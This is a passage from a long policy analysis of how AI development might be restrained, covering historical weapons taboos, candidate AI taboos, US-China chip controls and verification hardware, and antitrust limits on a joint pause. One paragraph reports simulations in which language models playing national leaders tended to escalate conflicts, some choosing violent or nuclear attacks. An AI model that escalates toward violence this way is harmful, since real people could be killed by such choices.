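According to a Chatham House study of past emergencies, crises open only a short window for new rules, and reforms last when the main actors have an incentive to keep them. Congress, for example, tightened bank supervision in 2010, while the 2008 financial crisis was still fresh. In 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, asked Congress to exempt banks of its size from the strictest rules, and Congress did so in 2018.

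A position is durable only if the developer keeps it when doing so hurts its business and no recent incident is in the news. Anthropic may face such a test in January, when it has to decide whether its security is good enough to start training. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if it isn't. Delaying again while OpenAI released a better model would be much stronger evidence of a durable position than the first delay.

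Bills in the new Congress will be another test of whether developers mean what they say, because lobbyists have to take positions on exact wording. Anthropic could show that it meant what Amodei wrote by opposing a weak national law that overrode stronger state ones, even if the law suited its business. OpenAI could support giving a regulator the power to block its own models, which Altman called disastrous in 2025. Campaign donations are just as revealing. If Brockman and other investors kept paying to defeat candidates who favour strict rules, OpenAI's public support for a slowdown would be much less credible.

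## Can a taboo against some uses of AI be cultivated?

Companies and governments can abandon a safety rule when it becomes inconvenient, but a taboo is harder to abandon because people who hold one don't weigh up the advantages of breaking it. For example, no modern finance minister proposes slavery as a way to cut labour costs. If governments came to feel that way about some uses of AI, their restraint would depend less on inspections and on who wins elections.

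Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, rather than as a record of non-use, which can have other causes. The United States used no nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, for example, but it had few of them and no major war to use them in. A taboo also differs from a rule, which can exist on paper while everyone looks for ways around it.

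Such a belief often shows in the excuses of those who defy it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do if nobody had thought landmines were wrong. Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and did not admit it until the last year of the war.

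### From a few campaigners to a habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the growth of an international norm into three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Other governments then follow quickly, mostly because they want to belong and to be well thought of. Eventually people take it for granted and stop discussing it.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when the American campaign began, and 1930. Another 48 did so in the next twenty years.

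20 / 82 ≈ 0.24 countries a year before 1930

48 / 20 = 2.4 countries a year afterwards

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the faster stage rarely begins before a third of all countries have adopted a norm. They admit that nobody can yet explain why it begins when it does. Which countries have adopted the norm also matters. Some are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain, for example, both made landmines, and in 1997 they decided to support a ban.

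Norms seem to spread best when they are clear and prohibit acts that fairly directly cause bodily harm to innocent people. It also helps if campaigners can connect the new prohibition to an older one.

### Poison gas

The taboo against chemical weapons began almost by accident. In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague banned shells that spread poisonous gas. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, explains that the delegates wanted to agree on something, and the shells were easy to give up because they didn't exist yet. The delegates could also build on an older stigma, since the same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons, as *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* notes.

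The ban failed its first test in 1915, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes how this got around the text, which covered only projectiles. Soldiers gradually got used to gas, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it one of the most humane weapons of the war.

Chemical companies and army gas departments then helped the taboo without meaning to. To win tariffs and budgets, they frightened the public with exaggerated stories about future gas attacks. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the campaign backfired by creating demand for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although his expert subcommittee had advised treating gas like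 any other weapon. Delegates accepted the ban partly because they thought it only repeated the promise made in The Hague. The treaty containing the ban never came into effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused its clause.

The taboo against gas grew stronger because armies didn't use it on the battlefields of the Second World War, even though fear of retaliation was a large part of why they held back. American senators later argued that gas must be especially bad if even Hitler hadn't used it in battle.

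Price rejects the idea that armies gave up gas because it was useless. An American general called it "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese troops in caves, and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. This is good evidence that gas had uses. But officers disagreed about its value for decades, and it must have been easier to stigmatise a weapon that many of them could do without.

### The bomb

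In polling soon after the atomic bombing of Japan, about 86% of Americans approved of it. Tannenwald attributes the change in attitudes since then to public protest, rivalry between the superpowers, the choices of individual leaders and the growing habit of not using the weapons.

President Truman took some of the earliest deliberate steps. He stopped the atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki, and in 1946 he gave control of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The American official who had drafted the phrase three years earlier said he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

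Protest grew after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, when people learned that radioactive fallout was getting into milk. The Soviet Union encouraged opposition to nuclear weapons because the United States had more of them. A petition started by a communist-led organisation collected 500 million signatures.

The American government resisted the taboo against nuclear weapons. In October 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo." For about five years he argued in speeches and articles that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons, while the armed forces built them into their plans. By 1958 President Eisenhower thought that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the policy. The taboo had already begun to form before the military stalemate between the superpowers helped consolidate it in the 1960s.

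This history is encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI without the early support of the strongest country. But the process took about fifteen years and depended on leaders who cared what foreigners thought of them.

### How deep does the nuclear taboo go?

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, varying each strike's chance of success. Roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. A real taboo shouldn't weaken so easily when costs and benefits change, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains.

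*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) updated President Truman's dilemma. In its scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Each group of respondents read about one of three attacks: a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

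Almost half of those offered the deadliest attack preferred it to the invasion, Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports. About 59% said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear attack, and the figure was nearly the same for 100,000 deaths as for 2 million. In the deadlier case, they accepted

2,000,000 / 20,000 = 100 Iranian civilians killed for each American soldier saved

Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's commitment to sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

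Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the surveys' invented scenarios lack real political stakes, and ran an experiment during the 2016 election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 article, describes the surveys as impressive but the theory behind them as flawed. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which used variations of the Iran scenario, found that answers depended heavily on context and personality.

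The most important reply is that leaders, not voters, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about what presidents and their advisers said in private, and a 2018 study by Reid Pauly found that American officials were reluctant to use the weapons even in Cold War war games. Leaders may also fear public opinion abroad more than at home. Schwartz (2024) quotes a secret American policy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war but that many more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just.

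The surveys still weaken the case for relying on public revulsion alone, and suggest that a taboo is safer when officials also build it into their procedures, as Truman did by keeping the bomb out of military hands. Professions can help too, since Finnemore and Sikkink describe professional training as a powerful way to make people take a norm for granted. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare is an early sign that some AI developers might help in a similar way.

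### Four deliberate campaigns

More recent campaigns have moved faster, partly because they aimed at narrower targets.

| Campaign | Where the line is | Years from start to ban |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | 9 (1986–1995) |
| Landmines | Mines that a person sets off | 5 (1992–1997) |
| Cluster munitions | Weapons that scatter bomblets, with technical exceptions | 5 (2003–2008) |
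| Heritable gene editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | No worldwide ban since scientists' 2015 appeal |

Sweden and the Red Cross led the campaign against blinding lasers. Governments banned the weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely, although the United States had been developing some and a Chinese company was advertising a portable model. Everyone understands what it means to go blind, and armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Armies could also keep their laser range-finders, because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind.

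Photographs of maimed children and a simple demand for a total ban helped the campaign against landmines. Sixty countries supported a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Campaigners against cluster munitions copied the method after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon left unexploded bomblets in fields and villages. They had to accept a more complicated rule, since their treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten heavy, self-destructing bomblets.

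Gene editing was the only one of the four in which scientists led the campaign against a use of their own research. The organisers of a 2015 summit declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the risks were better understood. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created some. Other scientists condemned him within hours, a Chinese court jailed him for three years, and China later made the practice a crime. The breach probably strengthened the norm because the response was so quick. But by late 2025, American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, so their investors evidently don't regard it as unthinkable.

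### Candidates in AI

People have proposed taboos on several uses of AI. The ratings below are judgements based on the older cases.

| Possible taboo | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Existing revulsion | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons | Mostly | No | High | Low |
| Weapons that choose human targets | Partly | Rarely | Medium | High in wartime |
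| Full recursive self-improvement | No | No | Low | Very high |
| Building superintelligence | No | Partly | Medium | Very high |

A taboo against letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the most promising candidate. It can build on people's existing revulsion toward nuclear weapons, much as the ban on gas built on revulsion toward poison. A country with missiles on submarines gives up little by abstaining, because it can retaliate even if its leaders take an hour to decide. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has more reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order after such an attack, though by most accounts it kept a few officers in the process.

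AI that advises the person who decides is a harder problem. The Pentagon wants to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI sorts incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only the computer's summary is still formally in control. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one experiment, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. These were games with artificial instructions, so they are weak evidence of how a military system would behave, but campaigners can use them as a vivid example.

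It is difficult even to say when a weapon chooses a human target. Some drones in Ukraine lock onto a target that a pilot has picked and keep going if the enemy jams the radio link. With different software, a similar drone could search an area and pick its own target, and the wreckage might look the same. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still be clearer than one on all autonomous weapons, because it would let ships shoot down missiles automatically.

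Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, has no obvious starting point. Developers are handing over their research to AI a little at a time, and a company could keep one employee to approve what the AI proposes. Few outsiders would notice or feel disgust. A rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period seems better suited to this problem than a taboo, because it doesn't depend on people finding the practice shocking.

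A taboo on superintelligence would have more public appeal. More than 100,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. Governments have also made the term less specific. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to call all AI "super intelligence". The United Nations helped to stigmatise the bomb by putting it in a separate category from ordinary weapons. Using one name for both a chatbot and a machine that could overpower humanity makes it harder to stigmatise the machine.

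### What leaders have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has not joined them, and none of these statements includes a way to check compliance. Even so, Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) counts nuclear command among the few areas where a red line for AI appears to be gaining support.

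Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

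Bessent's version covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but makes a weaker commitment on each. He said that no "major" military operation should start without a human "involved". Under that wording, a drone strike on a single car could start without a human because it is not a major operation, and an officer who approved a list of targets without reading it would count as involved. But vague or insincere statements can still matter. Tannenwald found that the superpowers joined disarmament talks partly for show, and that the talks helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons anyway.

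On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to make a wider promise by agreeing that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

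Burnham has chosen a good forum, because the G20 includes critical countries that an AI taboo needs, such as the United States, China, Russia and India. His message is less suitable, because almost any government can claim to follow the principle that "humans must keep control", and most of the compact consists of ordinary regulation. A short pledge on nuclear launch, signed by every nuclear power in the group, would be easier to remember and harder to reinterpret.

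Votes at the United Nations show how little numbers mean without the critical countries. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, which is

156 / 193 ≈ 81%

of the UN's members, far above the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest. But Russia voted against both, and the United States, which had supported the first, voted against the second. None of the resolutions bans a weapon.

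### What armies are doing

The war in Ukraine has pushed practice away from a taboo. Dasdan cites it as an example of how competition can overwhelm talks about restraint, because both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and jamming makes remote control unreliable, so it has strong reasons to make its drones more autonomous. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

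In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Pentagon used AI to help it choose targets faster. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much trust in AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

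American officials say that people approve such strikes. If ten officers had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent

10 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 14 minutes

on a target. That may be enough to check an address, but hardly enough to find out whether a building has become a school. A taboo that only requires a human to approve each strike would permit this kind of warfare. A better line would also require that the person have the time and information to refuse.

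### How long it takes and how taboos fail

All the main nuclear powers could promise within a few years to keep machines out of launch decisions, since several already have. Turning that promise into a taboo would take longer, because officers would have to train and plan on the assumption that machines have no part in the decision until the alternative seemed absurd. A UN expert called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013, and no treaty was in force thirteen years later. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each took five years to produce a treaty, but many of the governments that signed could easily do without the weapons.

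Chesterman thinks that major changes to international institutions need a crisis, and he traces the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. The ban on blinding lasers is a modest counterexample, since it needed no new institution and required armies to give up little. A disaster could speed up a taboo on autonomous weapons if people blamed the machine. But after the school bombing in Iran, people argued about whether the software, the intelligence or the officers were to blame.

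Recursive self-improvement may arrive before any taboo could form, since the nuclear taboo needed about fifteen years even with Hiroshima as a warning.

Taboos and near-taboos can also collapse. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. They did so openly and legally, after weighing the military benefits. The ban had become a respected rule in those countries, but their governments did not consider it unthinkable to break.

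A taboo is in more danger when others don't object to a violation. Price argues that someone has to uphold the taboo each time it is violated, and contrasts the Reagan administration, which played down Iraq's gas attacks, with President Obama, who responded publicly to Syria's gas attacks in 2013. Governments that say nothing about Ukraine's autonomous drones may find it hard to condemn the same weapons when Russia uses them, or when a less sympathetic country buys them.

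## Do efforts to build these conditions help or obstruct one another?

Better verification would strengthen a taboo against a use of AI, because a government that objects to a violation has a stronger case if it can prove what happened. But some efforts obstruct others. The United States withholds chips from China partly to stay ahead, and each new restriction gives China another reason to distrust the American hardware that could verify an agreement.

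### Does slowing down require a lead?

Supporters of tight controls argue that the United States needs a lead before it can slow down. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending six months of it, or a quarter, on safety. The same share would be one month of the present four-month lead, or just over two months of the nine-month lead that some expect under tighter controls. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that chips and the tools for making them are the most significant factor the United States can control in China's catching up.

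Rhodium Group thinks the dispute depends on whether the first country to have AI that builds its own successors would gain a decisive lead. If the effects came gradually, falling a few months behind would matter much less, and the United States could slow down without also having to hold China back.

Katzke and Futerman accept that the lead would be decisive but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let one state overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, a rival would have good reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it hoped to win the race itself, but successful chip controls would remove that hope. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Even if a state won the race, it might lose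 control of its own system. If it didn't, Katzke and Futerman expect the few people in charge to gain more power than a democracy could check.

Racing therefore defeats itself, on this view, because even the winner would have been better off if everyone had held back. Suppose a country values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
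| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2

Holding back is the better choice for each country as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and verification could give it that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The two camps disagree mainly about how much racing alone is worth. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong for a sudden leap to superintelligence and much weaker for ordinary progress, in which a country can be ahead without threatening anyone's survival.

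Chip controls make it safer for the United States to hold back, because China is less able to overtake it. But if China also held back, it would be freezing its position while it is behind.

US export controls have not ended talks with China on AI so far. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls, which is roughly what it has done. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules days before President Trump left to meet President Xi, and the two leaders still reached an understanding on military AI that month. Neither agreement allows inspections, so this is weak evidence that China would accept verification while the controls remain.

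### The H20 and the fear of hidden functions

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to reach or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause work on it.

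The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it may have wanted an excuse to protect Chinese chipmakers. China's later rationing of the H200 fits that explanation. Either way, the episode is bad news for joint verification, because fear of hidden functions, whether sincere or a pretext, would also be grounds for rejecting an American monitoring device. Congress has also promoted location checks as a way to keep chips out of China, which makes it harder to present the same technology as a neutral way to check compliance with a treaty.

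Rhodium's scenarios suggest how much of China's computing power such a device could reach. If the difference between its two policies consists of foreign chips, their share of the compute available to Chinese developers in 2030 under the looser policy would be about

14 / 20 = 70% if Chinese output grows slowly

13 / 33 ≈ 39% if it grows fast

Under strict enforcement, American chips would provide almost none of China's computing power, so an agreement that relied on functions built into those chips would miss nearly all of it, although China would also have less computing power.

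Better design could reduce the distrust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine how rival blocs might come to trust the same device. The blocs could review an existing design together, but some flaws are hard to find once a design is finished. For example, people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Creating a new design together would be safer, because each side would have to justify every choice when making it.

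If the two sides couldn't work together even on that, each could build its own security processor, and every chip would carry both. The chip would lock unless both processors produced the same output, so neither side could secretly approve a violation. Aarne and Petrie imagine the cost of the protection rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable. But either side might be able to shut down the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output.

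A shared design could also go into Chinese chips, so China wouldn't have to buy American ones to take part. Both sides would still have to register the AI chips that lacked the device.

### Few developers and concentrated power

A small number of developers makes supervision easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough that government assessors might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

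Lobbying is also easier when an industry has few firms. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $10 billion to the industry and winning it costs $1 billion. Each of five equal firms would gain $2 billion, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. Each of a hundred firms would gain only $0.1 billion and would wait for another to pay. The economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to lobbying in 1965, and it also explains why restraint is easier for a small group. A regulator that supervises five companies also depends on them for expertise, and it can't easily close one down if hospitals and armies rely on that company's models.

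Karpf notes that Anthropic was reportedly about to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Companies that earned even a small part of that would have enormous political influence.

Governments could keep the number of AI developers small while giving more people a say in what they build. Few countries enrich uranium, for example, but 35 sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A public body could set limits on training, and several countries could share access to the resulting models. This would reduce companies' control over the pace of AI development, but not the power of whoever commands the most capable models, possibly a government.

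American control can also push allies to develop AI themselves. Chatham House argues that Washington's unpredictability gives other countries reason not to rely on AI they don't control, and recommends spreading the infrastructure among like-minded states. That is a sensible precaution for them, but if it produced new frontier developers, more parties would have to sign any agreement.

### When competitors agree to slow down

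Five companies can negotiate a joint pause far more easily than fifty, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause resembles.

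Antitrust law may obstruct agreements between AI developers even when their purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies that case to a proposal under which a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would then stop work on similar models. If each developer decided alone, the legal risk would be small, but none could count on the others to pause. If each signed a contract with the same auditor, which would trigger the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a formal agreement between the developers, which would be the riskiest option. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work but would also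 prove that an agreement existed.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The suit claims this harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint uses Amodei's public request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal danger (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint cites no internal documents. A court may well find that public statements of support don't amount to an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

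Their caution already affects smaller forms of cooperation. An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't work together more on security. Miller argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the companies suggest. Both can be true, since a company may avoid a lawful meeting if it fears having to defend it in court.

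People have proposed three kinds of relief.

In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Justice Department can also issue business review letters, which tell companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed an antitrust exemption, and several of them welcomed guidance. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who brought the September suit.

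U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks drafted the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a legal exemption allowing developers to share information about serious AI risks and jointly delay training or release. Before a delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely for security. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk.

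The burden of proof is a good safeguard, although a leading developer might struggle to show that it gained nothing commercially from a pause. The draft is weaker on legitimacy because developers would only have to give notice, not get approval, and the public couldn't see the notices.

Congress could require developers by law to stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

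Senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the exemption has powerful opponents. The administration is against it, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows. The FTC's chair doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". An American exemption also wouldn't settle the matter in Europe, where Brussels stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

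Antitrust guidance is probably enough for sharing research on safety and security. For a joint pause, a legal duty is better than an exemption, because a duty removes most of the antitrust risk and lets elected officials decide how long the pause lasts.

### Where one condition supports another

Agreement among scientists can help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but radios were cheap and obviously useful. Similarly, if an international panel found that a safeguard worked, even without recommending it, an injured person could argue that a developer should have used it, whether or not its competitors did.

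Liability can also obstruct science, since anything developers tell the panel might help someone sue them. As a compromise, American aviation law bars lawyers from using the accident board's conclusions in a damages suit but lets them use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI incidents might encourage companies to cooperate, as long as lawyers could still use the panel's general findings about which safeguards work.

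Audits could help insurers return to a market they are leaving because they can't assess the risk. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company both inspected and insured boilers, so it had an interest in finding faults before they led to claims. Boilers exploded often enough for its engineers to learn which faults mattered. AI audits could likewise show insurers which faults lead to common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but not which would lead to a catastrophe that has never happened.

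Verification strengthens a taboo by making violations harder to deny, though it doesn't guarantee punishment. After the 2013 gas attack near Damascus, UN inspectors confirmed within a month that somebody had used sarin. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn, though probably mainly because of the threat of American air strikes. Later inspectors blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

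For military AI, a tamper-resistant log could record who approved a strike and how long they had looked at the target. It couldn't show whether they had thought about the decision, but a record of hundreds of ten-second approvals would embarrass the army responsible. Armies would resist sharing such records with an enemy, so national courts and parliaments are more likely to see them first.

### Technology first or politics first?

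The pause that Anthropic suggested in June would require proof that its rivals had stopped too, so the technology to verify a pause has to come before an agreement. Seismologists built the monitoring network for a nuclear test ban in this order, and it was ready when the politics changed. This approach works only if engineers can guess what a future treaty will need, both sides trust what they build, and there is enough time. The seismologists met the second condition by including scientists from both blocs, whereas American chip tracking does not involve both sides in this way.

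Governments can also reach a political agreement before the technology it depends on is ready, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol before most substitutes for CFCs were ready. This approach assumes that leaders will accept obligations before they can fully check compliance, and that they will strengthen a weak agreement later. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system for verifying compliance. The US-China dialogue might also stay weak, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that it must not "drift toward global governance".

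Waiting for either one is risky. Harack and colleagues think that verification in data centres needs five years of serious effort, so even a programme that started now would finish around the end of 2031. By 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking could have erased much of the American advantage. The United States might therefore have the most to offer China before it has a good way to check whether China is keeping its promises.

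Governments could agree now on things that inspectors can check with existing methods, such as the number of chips in declared data centres, while engineers from both countries develop better devices. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect an international body to begin with a rough interim standard and replace it later. This approach still requires enough political trust to let the first inspectors in, but much less than a full treaty would need.

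### Which conflicts are real choices?

Some of these conflicts come from poor design, while others would remain under any design.

| Conflict | What better design could remove | What governments would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and joint verification | Much of the fear of hidden functions | How much computing power China should have |
| Few developers and legitimacy | Private control over the pace of AI | How much power any small group may hold |
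| Few developers and antitrust law | Most of the legal risk of a required pause | How much competition to give up for safety |
| Liability and shared evidence | Some of the fear of reporting incidents | How much evidence victims may use |

The choice about chips is the hardest. The United States could offer to sell China advanced chips fitted with a jointly designed device, and both countries could install the same device at home. Each would learn more about the other's training runs, and China would have less reason to build a separate system. But China would gain much more computing power. If its own output grew slowly and the sales were as large as the foreign supply in Rhodium's looser scenario, the American advantage in computing power in 2030 would be about 5x instead of 17x. That could be a good trade if both governments were ready to limit their largest training runs, but not if they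 only wanted to monitor each other while they kept competing.

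## How quickly and how reliably could each condition be changed?

Several of these choices depend on timing. A jointly designed monitoring device is of little use in 2030 if engineers finish it in 2032, and export controls lose value as Chinese factories improve. Six measures help to compare the instruments:

- *First effect* is the time until some company or government behaves differently.
- *Full effect* is the time until the instrument has done most of what it can do.
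- *Chance of working* is the probability of reaching a stated goal if a government makes a serious effort.
- *Decay* is how fast the effect fades when nobody repeals anything.
- *Reversal* is how fast a later government could undo the measure.
- *One government alone* is whether a single government can achieve the goal without partners.

In the table, bold ratings are based on dates or data from past cases. The others, including all ratings of the chance of working, are judgements. "High" means a chance above two in three, and "low" means one below one in three.

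| Instrument | First effect | Full effect | Chance of working | Decay | Reversal | One government alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | **Weeks** | 1–2 years | Medium | Fast | **Weeks** | **Only for chips** |
| Scientific assessment | **Months** | 1–2 years | High for experts, low for governments | Fast | Slow | No |
| Verification hardware | Under a year | 5–8 years | Medium | Slow | Slow | No |
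| Liability | **About a year** | 2–4 years | High for common harms, low for catastrophes | Slow | Medium | **Yes** |
| Purchasing | **Months** | 1 year | High for cheap conditions, low for costly ones | Fast | **Months** | **Yes** |
| Taboo | 1–3 years | **Over 10 years** | Low | Slow | Slow | No |

Export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers at least six months behind. The November rule disrupted chip shipments within weeks, but it should affect models only from 2027. Success is uncertain because the lag is now about four months, and the forecasts of a nine-month lag come from interested parties. Chinese chip production and smuggling weaken the controls over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia alone. Washington has also lifted some controls within weeks. To restrict chipmaking machines,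 it needs the cooperation of allies.

A scientific panel is meant to get experts to agree on the facts and governments to act on them. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, and most experts could agree on narrow questions within two years. But governments often accept a finding without acting on it, and findings about AI's abilities are out of date within a year. A government that leaves a panel can't withdraw what the panel has published. A purely national panel would persuade few people in other countries.

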